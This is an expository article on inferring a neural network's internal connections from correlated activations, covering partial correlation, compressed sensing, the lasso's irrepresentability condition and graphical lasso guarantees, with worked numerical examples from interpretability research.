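# Inferring a neural network's internal connections from activation correlations: what sparse-recovery theory guarantees

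## What does it mean to infer a model's internal connections from correlated activations?

A neural network computes its output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, using numbers set by training rather than chosen individually by engineers. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that even the people who design such systems often cannot follow how they reach an answer, except by reading the text the systems produce while reasoning. Interpretability research tries to make these internal workings understandable.

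In one approach to interpretability, a researcher runs a network on many inputs, records the values of its internal parts each time, and tries to infer which parts feed into which from how those values rise and fall together. Neuroscientists have faced the same problem for longer. *A Review of Network Inference Techniques for Neural Activation Time Series* (Panagopoulos, 2018) explains that observing the physical connections between neurons is slow and costly, so researchers infer them from neural activity. Statistical theorems give conditions under which such inference succeeds, provided the hidden network is sparse, meaning that each part has direct links to only a few others. It is much less clear whether a language model meets those conditions.

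### Units, features and circuits

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into short pieces called tokens and pass them through a stack of layers. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, distinguish multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process information at one position in the text, from attention layers, which move information between positions. An MLP layer consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. The fixed numbers in these calculations are the weights. An activation is the number that a part of the network produces on a particular input. A "unit" is whichever part a researcher treats as a node, whether a neuron, a head, or one of the learned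 features described below.

Each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and every later layer takes its input from that sum. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced this view of the architecture. This matters for tracing connections because a unit in layer 3 can affect a unit in layer 20 without going through the layers in between.

A circuit is a small part of this web of calculations that accounts for the model's behaviour on some task, such as choosing the name that completes a sentence. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) estimated which subgraph of a given size best approximates a model's full output. They found that a small subgraph, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce the top of the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

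Individual neurons make poor nodes for a circuit diagram, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore often replace neurons with the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train to rewrite the activations of the original model. Given a vector h of d activations, the SAE computes a much longer vector

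z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

and then tries to rebuild the original as ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. Here σ is a nonlinear function that sets most entries of z to zero, and the matrices W and offsets b are what the SAE learns. Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty that keeps z sparse. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and many features turn out to respond to something a person can name, such as sport or a particular grammatical structure. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, caution that this objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity only. A feature may be easy to name without being a variable that the model itself computes with.

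These dictionaries of features are large. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. Each SAE has between 16,000 and 1 million features, and they aimed for between 10 and 150 to be active at a time.

### Covariance, partial correlation and the precision matrix

The covariance of two units is the average, over many inputs, of the product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when the two tend to be high together. The covariance matrix Σ lists the covariance of every pair. Dividing each entry by the two units' standard deviations gives the correlation matrix, whose entries range from −1 to 1.

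A correlation between two units may come entirely from other units. The partial correlation removes this contribution as far as a linear calculation can. As Yatsenko, Josić and colleagues (2015) define it in *Improved Estimation and Interpretation of Correlations in Neural Circuits*, one predicts each of the two units from all the remaining ones by linear regression, keeps the part of each that the prediction misses, and correlates these leftovers. There is a shortcut that gives every pair at once. Inverting the covariance matrix yields the precision matrix Θ = Σ⁻¹, and the partial correlation of units i and j is

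−Θ_ij / √(Θ_ii Θ_jj).

A zero in the precision matrix therefore means that two variables have zero partial correlation. If the variables are jointly Gaussian, it also means that the two are independent once all the others are known. For other distributions, a zero rules out only a linear relation, and the two may still be dependent in some other way.

Suppose three units form a chain in which A feeds B and B feeds C. A varies randomly with variance 1, B equals 0.8 times A plus independent noise of variance 0.36, and C equals 0.8 times B plus fresh independent noise of the same variance. All three units then have variance 1. Neighbours correlate at 0.8, and A and C correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, although no direct link joins them. A researcher who drew a link between every pair of strongly correlated units would wrongly connect A to C.

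To find the partial correlation of A and C, predict each from B. The best prediction is 0.8B in both cases, and the covariance of what remains is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0. The whole of the correlation between A and C ran through B. The same calculation for every pair gives:

| Pair | Correlation | Entry in the precision matrix | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 | −2.22 | 0.62 |
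| B and C | 0.80 | −2.22 | 0.62 |
| A and C | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |

The contrast grows with the size of the network. In a chain of ten such units, all 45 pairs correlate, and even the two ends have a correlation of about 0.13, but only nine pairs have a non-zero partial correlation. Dense correlations can therefore come from a sparse network, and inverting the covariance matrix recovers the sparse pattern. Researchers who use this approach hope that something similar is true of language models. The standard tool for exploiting such sparsity is the graphical lasso, which searches directly for a sparse precision matrix.

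### Weights, computation and dependence

A model's "connections" can mean its weights, its computational graph, or its dependence graph.

The weights are fixed once training ends, and anyone holding the model can read them. The computational graph is the directed graph of which unit's value enters the calculation of which other unit's value, and circuits are parts of it. The weights are closely related to this graph, but identifying a circuit takes much more than listing them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it as about 331 million direct weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The size of a weight was a poor guide to its importance. For the token "IN", the largest weight onto the next-token prediction favoured "utions", which never follows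 "IN" in the training data. This connection exists only because many connections have to share the narrow residual stream, and whenever it changes the output it makes the prediction worse. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only about 0.01 nats, compared with a loss of about 3.33 at the end of training.

The dependence graph has an undirected edge between two units when their entry in the precision matrix is not zero, so for the chain above it is A – B – C. Unlike the weights, the graph depends on the inputs as well as the model. Suppose one feature responds to French text and another to accented letters. The two will correlate on a mixed collection of documents but will hardly vary on a collection of English legal contracts, even though the weights are the same.

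A covariance matrix determines only one of these objects, the dependence graph. Inferring the computational graph from it requires further assumptions about direction, noise and whether the researcher has measured all the relevant units. Regressing C on B in the chain returns the true weight of 0.8, but only because the chain is linear and complete. A weight between two features that are never active together doesn't affect the recordings, so no analysis of them could estimate it.

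Neuroscientists call the statistical relationships between neurons' activity functional connectivity, to distinguish them from the physical wiring. Yatsenko and colleagues treat functional connectivity as a source of hypotheses about anatomy, since correlations between neurons can also arise from common inputs, oscillations or background fluctuations. Similarly, Lamsiyah and colleagues consider the coactivation of features in a language model weak evidence that a feature is part of a mechanism. They ask for at least a targeted intervention (setting the feature's value by hand) that has the predicted effect on the model's behaviour.

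The choice between correlation and partial correlation affects which connections a method infers. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a graph that links SAE features in adjacent layers according to the plain correlation of their activations across a prompt's tokens. If A and B from the chain are two features in the same layer, and C is a feature in the next layer that only B feeds, then A and C still correlate at 0.64, and such a graph could well link A to C. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead regresses each feature in the later layer on all the features of the earlier layer together, with a penalty (the lasso) that sets most coefficients to zero. With enough data and a light penalty, such a regression would put nearly all of the weight on B and almost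 none on A.

### Too little data, or data that cannot decide

An inferred graph can be wrong for two reasons. The first is estimation error, which arises because a researcher can only estimate the covariance matrix from a finite number of inputs. In the chain, the true partial correlation of A and C is zero, but the estimate is typically off by about 0.1 after 100 inputs and by about 0.01 after 10,000.

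The difficulty grows with the number of units. Yatsenko and colleagues note that the amount of recorded data increases in proportion to the number of neurons, while the number of pairs increases with its square. Fifty units have 1,225 pairs, and 16,000 features have about 128 million. Inverting the covariance matrix also amplifies small errors in the covariances into larger errors in the partial correlations. More samples reduce these errors. In simulations with 50 variables and between 250 and 4,000 samples, Yatsenko and colleagues found that every estimator they tried came closer to the truth as the sample grew, and that estimators that assumed the correct kind of structure needed the fewest samples to get close. Samples are also easier to collect from a language model than from a brain, since every token of text supplies one. Turner and colleagues averaged over roughly 537 million tokens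 to measure the effects of weights in their tiny model.

The other reason is a lack of identifiability. A structure is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the data, even with unlimited data. The direction of the chain is not identifiable, because the covariance matrix is exactly the same if C feeds B and B feeds A, with the same coefficients and noise, or if B feeds both A and C. More samples wouldn't reveal the direction, so outside information is needed. Yin and colleagues, for instance, allow earlier layers to influence later ones but never the reverse.

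The two problems are hard to tell apart from the output alone, because a method with a sparsity penalty will return a sparse graph whether or not the data determine a unique one. Yin and colleagues describe their result as a dependency skeleton, a sparse summary of the strongest linear dependencies among the units they included. They do not appeal to identifiability theorems, because the assumptions of those theorems (no missing causes, independent noise, a correct linear form) hold only approximately in a transformer.

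### Why use correlations when the weights are readable?

Neuroscientists infer a brain's wiring from its activity because the wiring is hard to observe. An AI model's connections are already stored in a file, so it is fair to ask why anyone would infer them from activations.

A major reason to infer connections from correlated activations is that it can take less computation than testing them directly. The direct test of whether one unit affects another is to intervene on the first and observe what changes downstream. In its basic form, this requires a separate intervention for every candidate link, and two layers with 16,000 features each have 256 million candidates between them. Faster approximations based on gradients exist, but according to Yin and colleagues the leading one still needs two forward passes and one backward pass through the model for each input, whereas their regression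 needs a single forward pass to record the activations. Their proof that the regression takes less computation holds only for certain combinations of text length, model width and number of recorded locations. The computation for the regression also grows with the square of the dictionary size, so a dictionary of 1 million features would mean a trillion coefficients for each pair of layers.

Large dictionaries also make the weights less useful. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of up to 30 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a method related to the SAE that learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers. They found that features that never fire together on real text can still have large weights between them. One remedy they used was to multiply each weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together.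 Many more of the top-ranked connections were then interpretable, but some connections with extremely small weights also moved up the ranking, so much of the ranking depended on the activation statistics.

Finally, many people who want to examine a model do not have its weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that AI companies often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access, where they can only send queries and read the replies. White-box access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model. Grey-box access is between the two and can include hidden activations, which a company could provide through a controlled interface without sharing the parameters. An evaluator with those activations could compute a covariance matrix but could not check the resulting graph against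 the weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an interface of roughly this kind, which would run on secure hardware and release analytical signals without the raw parameters, though the part specific to evaluations is still an untested design.

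## When do compressed sensing and the lasso recover a sparse set of inputs?

The smallest version of the problem is to find which upstream units feed a single unit, given its activations and those of every unit upstream of it. If the unit computes a fixed weighted sum of its inputs, this is a regression with thousands of candidates, only a few of which are actual inputs. Compressed sensing, a theory from signal processing, covers this problem when an engineer designs the measurements. The theory of the lasso also covers noisy data whose correlations nobody designed.

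### Recovering a sparse vector from few measurements

Compressed sensing starts from the equation

y = Ax.

Here x is an unknown list of m numbers, only k of which are not zero, and A is a known table with n rows and m columns. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries of x, with the weights given by one row of A, and y is the list of the n results. When n is smaller than m, infinitely many lists fit the results exactly, so recovering x requires using the fact that it is sparse. Searching through subsets of entries for the solution with the fewest non-zero entries is impractical when m = 16,000 and k = 20, because there are about 5 × 10⁶⁵ subsets of size k.

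The practical alternative is to choose, among all the solutions that fit, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which a computer can find quickly. Take two unknowns, a and b, and the single measurement a + 2b = 2. Minimising the sum of squares gives a = 0.4 and b = 0.8, which is not sparse, while minimising the sum of absolute values gives a = 0 and b = 1. Reducing an entry that is already small barely lowers the sum of squares, but it lowers the sum of absolute values by the full amount of the reduction, which pushes the minimum to a point where some entries are zero.

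The answer can still be wrong. If the truth is a = 2 and b = 0, the measurement is the same, so the output is still a = 0 and b = 1. Success therefore depends on A. Suppose x is the truth, with k nonzero entries, and x + h fits equally well, so that Ah = 0. The sum of absolute values of x + h can be no larger than that of x only if at least half of h's own sum lies on the k positions where x is nonzero. If A maps no nonzero vector with at least half its sum on k positions to zero, every other solution has a larger sum than x, and x is recovered. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2010), in *Restricted Eigenvalue Properties for Correlated Gaussian Designs*, call this condition the restricted nullspace property. It is necessary and sufficient for recovering every k-sparse vector from noiseless data.

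Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, work with a stronger condition, the restricted isometry property. For every set T of at most S columns, and every list of coefficients c for those columns, it requires

(1 − δ_S)‖c‖² ≤ ‖A_T c‖² ≤ (1 + δ_S)‖c‖²

with a small δ_S, where ‖c‖² is the sum of squares. Any few columns of A must behave almost as if they were at right angles and of length 1, so that two different sparse vectors can't produce nearly the same results. If δ_3k + 3δ_4k is below 2, recovery from noiseless data is exact. With noise of total size ε, the error is at most a constant times ε, and the constant is about 8.8 when δ_4k is 0.2. If x is only roughly sparse, the bound gains a term proportional to the total size of its small entries divided by √k. That extension matters for neural networks, where few weights are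 exactly zero.

Random matrices have this property with surprisingly few rows. If the entries of A are independent Gaussian numbers or random signs, on the order of k log(m/k) measurements suffice with very high probability. Candes and colleagues credit David Donoho with a closely related result for Gaussian matrices. The logarithm appears because the matrix must avoid badly distorting any set of k columns. The chance that it badly distorts one particular set falls exponentially with n, while the number of sets grows roughly as (m/k)^k, so n has to exceed some multiple of k log(m/k) to make the chance of distorting any of them negligible. For 20 non-zero entries out of 16,000, k log(m/k) is about 134.

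### From chosen measurements to recorded activations

The same equation describes a unit in a model and its possible inputs:

| Symbol | In compressed sensing | In a model |
|---|---|---|
| x | The unknown signal | The weights from m upstream units to one downstream unit |
| A row of A | A measurement that the engineer designs | The upstream activations on one prompt |
| y | The measured results | The downstream unit's activations |
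| k | Number of non-zero entries in the signal | Number of upstream units that feed the unit |

(Interpretability researchers also apply compressed sensing with the features as the sparse unknown and the neurons as the measurements, as Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) do in *From superposition to sparse codes*.)

The estimate that 134 or even 1,000 prompts could be enough to find 20 inputs among 16,000 rests on a guarantee that assumes A is drawn at random. Raskutti and colleagues point out that outside compressed sensing, statisticians rarely get to choose A. For example, someone who predicts heart disease from diet and exercise must accept that people who exercise more also tend to eat better. A researcher who records a model's activations is in the same position, because the text and the model's earlier layers determine the correlations between the columns of A.

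Correlation quickly breaks restricted isometry. If two columns of length 1 have correlation r, combining them with coefficients 1 and −1 gives a vector with squared length 2 − 2r instead of 2, so δ_2 is at least r. Even for a single true input, the condition of Candes and colleagues therefore fails when any two upstream units have a correlation of 0.5 or more. It fails for the chain A → B → C, where neighbours have a correlation of 0.8. Recovery may still succeed, because restricted isometry is sufficient but not necessary.

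A model also differs from the typical compressed sensing problem in that measurements are plentiful. If there are more prompts than upstream units, the columns are linearly independent and there is no noise, ordinary algebra recovers x without assuming sparsity. Noise makes a sparse method necessary again, because least squares then gives every candidate a small non-zero weight. Even if the model's calculation contains no randomness, a linear regression on a chosen set of units will leave something unexplained, and the theory treats this remainder as noise.

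### The lasso and the irrepresentability condition

The lasso allows for noise by balancing fit against size. It chooses x to minimise

(1/2n)‖y − Ax‖² + λ Σ|x_j|,

where the penalty λ sets the price of each unit of weight. A larger λ sets more weights to exactly zero and shrinks the rest. This shrinkage is where the trouble starts.

Suppose the lasso has found exactly the true inputs, with unlimited data and no noise. It will still have shrunk their weights, so part of y remains unexplained. Any other unit that correlates with this leftover could help to explain it. The lasso leaves such a unit at zero only if its covariance with the leftover is at most λ. The leftover is itself proportional to λ, so λ cancels from the comparison. What remains is a condition on the covariances alone. For every unit j that is not an input,

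|C_jS (C_SS)⁻¹ sign(x_S)| < 1,

where S is the set of true inputs, C_SS holds the covariances among them, C_jS holds their covariances with j, and sign(x_S) lists the signs of their weights. In practice, one regresses unit j on the true inputs, gives each coefficient a plus or a minus according to the sign of that input's true weight, and adds them up. The total must lie between −1 and 1.

This is the irrepresentability condition. Zhao and Yu prove in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (2006) that if the total stays below 1 by a fixed margin, the probability that the lasso finds the true set approaches 1 as the sample grows. They also prove that, for a fixed number of candidates, the lasso cannot reliably find the true set if the total exceeds 1. Meinshausen and Bühlmann independently reached essentially the same condition in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the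 Lasso* (2006), where they run a lasso on every node of a graph. They called it neighbourhood stability.

Strong correlations alone do not violate the condition. Zhao and Yu show that it always holds when correlations shrink by the same factor with each further step between two variables, as they do along the chain (0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on). If C is the target and B its only input, then A has a coefficient of 0.8 on B, which is below the limit of 1. The condition can fail when several true inputs jointly predict another unit. If the pattern of correlations is unknown, the condition is guaranteed only when every correlation is below 1/(2k − 1), or about 0.026 for 20 inputs.

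Zhao and Yu tested how often the condition holds by drawing 1,000 random covariance matrices for each of several problem sizes. With 256 candidate inputs, it held for 19.5% of the matrices when there were 32 true inputs and for none when there were 64. Random matrices are a crude stand-in for a model's activations, but a researcher can't simply check the condition on real data, because it depends on the true inputs, which the researcher is trying to find.

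### A failure that more samples do not cure

Let X1 and X2 be independent upstream units with variance 1, and let the downstream unit be y = X1 + X2, with or without independent noise. A third upstream unit does not feed y, but it correlates with both inputs:

X3 = 0.6 X1 + 0.6 X2 + noise,

where the noise has variance 0.28, so that X3 also has variance 1. The coefficients of X3 on the true inputs are 0.6 and 0.6, and both true weights are positive. The total is 1.2, and the condition fails.

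With unlimited data, one can solve this lasso by hand:

| Penalty λ | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Weight on X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| Truth | 1 | 1 | 0 |

X3 enters first because its covariance with y is 1.2, while that of each true input is only 1. For penalties λ between 0.7 and 1.2, it is the only unit in the model. As the penalty falls further, the true inputs enter, but X3 keeps a weight of about 0.71λ, which is never zero while there is a penalty. Adding one unit of weight to X3 allows the lasso to remove 0.6 from each of X1 and X2, which lowers the sum of absolute weights by 0.2. The prediction error grows only with the square of the weight moved, so a small enough move always lowers the lasso's objective. Removing the penalty doesn't help, because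 least squares on a finite sample also gives X3 a non-zero weight.

In Zhao and Yu's simulation of this kind, the third variable had a coefficient of 2/3 on each input, the true weights were 2 and 3, and the sample size was 1,000. The lasso selected the third variable first and never dropped it. When they changed the first weight to −2, the two coefficients cancelled in the total, the condition held, and the lasso selected the correct set at a suitable penalty. The lasso can therefore fail for one downstream unit and succeed for another, even when the same three correlated units are the candidate inputs for both.

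### How many samples the lasso needs when the condition holds

If the upstream units are independent Gaussian variables, the required sample size has a sharp threshold. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, proves that, for large problems, the lasso almost surely recovers the signs and positions of all the non-zero weights if

n > 2k log(m − k) + k + 1

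and almost surely fails below that number. For 20 inputs among 16,000 candidates the formula gives about 408 samples, and for 20 among a million about 574. Enlarging the dictionary of candidates is therefore cheap in samples, as long as they stay independent. In Wainwright's simulations with 128, 256 and 512 candidates, the success rate rose steeply around the predicted threshold, and more steeply in the larger problems.

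When n is a fixed fraction of m, noiseless compressed sensing can recover a number of non-zero entries proportional to m, but with noise the lasso can recover only on the order of m/log m. The true weights must also clearly exceed both the penalty and the sampling error, so the lasso may miss a real but very weak connection.

For correlated Gaussian inputs, Wainwright proves that it is enough to multiply the main term of the formula by C_max/(ε²C_min). Here ε is the margin by which the irrepresentability condition holds for every pattern of signs, C_max is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of all the candidates, and C_min is the smallest eigenvalue among the true inputs. A margin of 0.1 contributes a factor of 100, which raises 408 samples to about 39,000. If C_max/C_min is also 100, the bound rises to about 3.9 million. For comparison, Turner and colleagues used more than a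 hundred times as many tokens to measure weights in their tiny model. The bound goes to infinity as the margin approaches zero, and no sample size is large enough once the total in the irrepresentability condition exceeds 1, as in the X3 example.

A more common problem is the choice of the penalty λ. Researchers often set it by cross-validation, which picks the value that best predicts held-out data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann show that the best penalty for prediction is too small to recover the true set of variables. In their example, all the variables are independent except for one correlated pair, yet the probability of selecting a wrong set approaches 1 as the data grow. Predicting a unit's activation well is therefore poor evidence that a regression has found the unit's inputs.

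### Small errors without the right units

A weaker condition is enough for accurate weights. Bickel, Ritov and Tsybakov (2008), in *Simultaneous analysis of Lasso and Dantzig selector*, introduced the restricted eigenvalue condition, which requires

‖Aδ‖ / (√n ‖δ_J‖) ≥ κ > 0

for every set J of at most k positions and every non-zero vector δ whose entries outside J add up, in absolute value, to at most three times those inside. The errors of the lasso take this concentrated form with high probability, so the condition ensures that any sizeable error in the weights would produce a visible error in the predictions. Unlike restricted isometry, it does not ask for columns at nearly right angles. With noise of standard deviation σ and a suitable penalty, the total absolute error in the weights is then at most a constant times

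(σk/κ²) √(log m / n),

and four times as much data halves it.

Raskutti and colleagues prove that data from a correlated Gaussian distribution satisfy this condition with high probability if the distribution's covariance matrix does and n is at least of order k log m. Their result covers many cases where restricted isometry fails. Van de Geer and Bühlmann (2009), in *On the conditions used to prove oracle results for the Lasso*, likewise argue that the condition allows a fairly general class of data. The condition is hard to check on a particular matrix because its definition covers every set of k columns. *Linear Functional Testing with General Loadings in Sparse Regression* (2026) describes direct verification as computationally difficult and relies on Gaussian assumptions instead.

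The X3 example satisfies the restricted eigenvalue condition because the smallest eigenvalue of the three units' covariance matrix is about 0.15, so the bound applies. The table is consistent with the bound, since the weights approach 1, 1 and 0 as the penalty falls, even though the selected set is wrong in every row. Bickel and colleagues also bound the number of units that the lasso selects, but only by 64k times a factor that depends on the correlations. For 20 true inputs, that limit is at least 1,280 units, and the bound doesn't guarantee that the selected units include the 20 true inputs.

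This is good enough for someone who wants only the strong connections. Discarding all the weights below 0.1 in the last lasso row of the table leaves X1 and X2. This works if the true weights are well above the error, and it suggests that the problem comes from the plain lasso rather than the data. The covariance matrix of X1, X2 and X3 is invertible, so with unlimited data only one set of weights fits best.

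Several modified methods use this. Zhao and Yu note that when samples outnumber candidates, one can run ordinary least squares and set the small weights to zero. The adaptive lasso runs a second regression in which each candidate's penalty is inversely proportional to the size of its first estimate. With the estimates from the λ = 0.1 row, the relative penalties are about 1.17 for each true input and 14 for X3. The comparison changes from 1.2 against 1 to 1.4 against 14, and X3 drops out. According to *Adaptive Lasso for High Dimensional Regression and Gaussian Graphical Modeling* (2009), this method can select the right variables under restricted eigenvalue conditions, but it requires stronger assumptions about the sparsity and the smallest true weight. In *Stability Selection* (2008), Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that a randomised lasso, run repeatedly on subsamples, can also find the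 true set where the ordinary lasso cannot.

### What resembles X3 in a model

Overlapping features could plausibly violate this condition. For example, a network might have one feature for football, another for tennis and a general feature for sport that is active whenever either of the others is. A downstream unit might receive input from only the two specific features. If those two are independent, rare and equally common, the general feature, rescaled to variance 1, has a coefficient of about 0.71 on each. The total is 1.41, so the condition fails by more than it does for X3. With ten specific features, and a unit that receives input from all ten with positive weights, the total would be about 3.2.

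The residual stream carries information forward, so a researcher who includes features from several layers may well include the same property more than once. A noisy copy of one input, rescaled to the same variance, has a coefficient just below 1, say 0.95. The condition still holds, but the margin of 0.05 multiplies Wainwright's sufficient sample size by 400. Without the rescaling, a copy with twice the amplitude has a coefficient close to 2, and the lasso will select it instead of the original because it can make the same contribution with half the weight.

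The modified methods also cannot distinguish an input from an exact copy of it. If X3 equals X1 on every input, a weight of 1 on X1, a weight of 1 on X3 and a weight of one half on each all give identical predictions. The restricted eigenvalue condition rules this case out because, as Bickel and colleagues show, it requires any 2k columns to be linearly independent. An input that is an exact combination of other inputs is a worse problem, because the sparsity assumption then favours the wrong answer. Remove the noise from the earlier example and let X3 be (X1 + X2)/√2. The true description of the downstream unit has two inputs, but 1.41 × X3 predicts it perfectly with one. Both the lasso and an exhaustive search for the smallest set of inputs would return X3 alone. To tell the two descriptions apart, a researcher would have to set X3 by hand or find inputs on which it differs from (X1 + X2)/√2.

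## What does the graphical lasso guarantee?

The lasso finds the inputs of one unit. To map a whole network, a researcher can run one lasso regression per unit or use the graphical lasso, which estimates the whole precision matrix at once under a sparsity penalty. The best-known theorem about the graphical lasso resembles the one for the lasso, but its irrepresentability condition concerns pairs of variables and is harder to satisfy. Even the three-unit chain A → B → C can violate it.

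### Why a zero in the precision matrix means independence

If p variables are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, their probability density is proportional to

exp(−½ Σ_i Σ_j Θ_ij x_i x_j).

With every other variable held fixed, the only term in the log-density that contains both x_i and x_j is −Θ_ij x_i x_j. The density therefore splits into one factor that depends on x_i and another that depends on x_j if and only if Θ_ij is zero. Such a split means that the two variables are independent given all the others.

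Each row of Θ also describes a regression of one variable on the others. Given the other variables, x_i is Gaussian with variance 1/Θ_ii, and the coefficient of x_j in the best prediction of x_i is −Θ_ij/Θ_ii. In the chain, where Θ_AA is 2.78, this predicts A as 0.8B. A unit's neighbours in the dependence graph are exactly the variables with non-zero coefficients in its regression.

### The objective and its solution

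The graphical lasso takes the sample covariance matrix S and chooses the positive definite matrix Θ that minimises

trace(ΘS) − log det Θ + λ Σ_{i≠j} |Θ_ij|.

The trace term is the average of xᵀΘx over the samples, and it is large when Θ makes the observed data improbable. Minimising this term alone would shrink Θ towards zero. The log-determinant term, which comes from the normalising constant of the density, prevents this because −log det Θ grows without limit as Θ shrinks. Together the two terms are the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, up to constants. They are minimised at Θ = S⁻¹ if that inverse exists, but it does not when there are fewer samples than variables. The third term, the penalty, sets many off-diagonal entries to zero. *High-dimensional covariance estimation by minimizing ℓ1-penalized log-determinant divergence* (Ravikumar, Wainwright and colleagues, 2008) shows that the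 penalty also guarantees a unique solution as long as every variable varies in the sample.

At the minimum of the graphical lasso objective, the fitted covariance matrix Θ⁻¹ has the same diagonal as S. For each pair with an edge, the fitted covariance differs from the observed one by exactly λ, and for each pair without an edge by at most λ. The graphical lasso can therefore leave out an edge only if the other edges imply a covariance within λ of the observed value.

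This rule is enough to work out what happens to the chain with unlimited data. Shrinkage lowers the fitted covariances of A–B and B–C from 0.8 to 0.8 − λ. Without an A–C edge, the fitted covariance of A and C is the product of these two, while the observed value is 0.64:

| Penalty λ | Fitted covariance of neighbours | Implied covariance of A and C | Gap from 0.64 | False A–C edge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
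| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.63 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.624 | 0.016 | Yes |

If ρ is the correlation between neighbours and λ is the penalty, the gap is 2ρλ − λ², which is at most λ only when λ is at least 2ρ − 1. For ρ = 0.8, only penalties between 0.6 and 0.8 give the right graph, and a researcher who didn't already know the graph would have little reason to choose a penalty in that range. The theory also requires the penalty to shrink as the amount of data grows, so that weaker edges can be detected, and the false edge appears once the penalty falls below 0.6. For ρ below 0.5, every penalty smaller than ρ gives the right graph.

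*Sparse inverse covariance estimation with the lasso* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2007) introduced the standard algorithm. It updates its estimate of the covariance matrix one row and column at a time. Each update is a lasso regression of one variable on all the others, and it cycles through the variables until the estimate stops changing. On a 2007 computer, the algorithm solved a problem with 1,000 variables in about a minute, and in the paper's tests it was 50 to 2,000 times faster than the competing method. A dictionary of 16,000 features has about 256 times as many pairs as that 1,000-variable problem.

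### Two alternatives: neighbourhood selection and CLIME

Neighbourhood selection, the node-by-node lasso of Meinshausen and Bühlmann, joins two variables if either one's regression selects the other (the OR rule) or only if both do (the AND rule). It uses the observed covariances among the predictors, whereas the graphical lasso algorithm of Friedman and colleagues uses the fitted ones, which the penalty has already shrunk.

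In the chain, the lasso that predicts A leaves an unexplained covariance with C of only 0.8λ, so it excludes C. The graphical lasso shrinks both links on the path from A to C, which makes the error almost twice as large.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that their condition holds on every graph without cycles. They allow the number of variables to grow as any power of the sample size, and in simulations their method was reasonably accurate on graphs with several thousand nodes, using a few hundred observations. However, the separate regressions may disagree with one another and may not combine into a valid precision matrix.

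*A Constrained L1 Minimization Approach to Sparse Precision Matrix Estimation* (Cai, Liu and Luo, 2011) introduces CLIME, a method that does not require irrepresentability. CLIME minimises the sum of the absolute entries of Θ while keeping every entry of SΘ − I within λ of zero, where I is the identity matrix, so Θ must nearly invert S. The problem splits into one linear programme per column. This gives two estimates for each pair, and CLIME keeps the one smaller in absolute value.

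For data with light tails, the largest error in any entry is at most a constant times

M² √(log p / n),

where M is an upper bound on the sum of absolute values in any column of the true Θ. This guarantee concerns the sizes of the entries, so finding the graph takes a further step that discards small ones. It also weakens when variables nearly duplicate each other. Two variables with a correlation of 0.95 and no other neighbours have M = 20, compared with 1 for independent variables, and the bound then requires 160,000 times as many samples for the same absolute error.

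### The theorem of Ravikumar and colleagues

The main guarantee for the graphical lasso uses the following quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d | The largest number of non-zero entries in any row of the true Θ, including the diagonal |
| θ_min | The smallest absolute value of a non-zero off-diagonal entry of Θ |
| E | The pairs joined by an edge, together with the diagonal |
| N | The pairs with no edge |
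| Γ | Σ ⊗ Σ, a matrix with a row and a column for every pair of variables |

The entry of Γ for pairs (i, j) and (k, l) is Σ_ik Σ_jl. For Gaussian data, Γ amounts to the covariance matrix of the products x_i x_j, so it describes pairs in the way that Σ describes single variables. The irrepresentability condition requires some margin α above zero such that, in every row of

Γ_NE (Γ_EE)⁻¹,

the absolute values add up to at most 1 − α. In words, one regresses the product for each missing edge on the products for all the true edges and the squares of the variables. The absolute coefficients must add up to less than 1.

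Suppose that this condition holds, the samples are independent, and the data are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are no more common than under some Gaussian distribution. With a penalty proportional to √(log p / n) and a sample size of at least order d² log p, the theorem gives three results with high probability:

- Every entry of the estimate is within a constant times √(log p / n) of the truth.
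- The estimated graph contains no false edges.
- It contains every true edge whose entry in Θ exceeds this error bound.

The last result sets the smallest detectable edge. To recover all the edges and their signs, the sample size must be at least of order

(d² + 1/θ_min²) log p.

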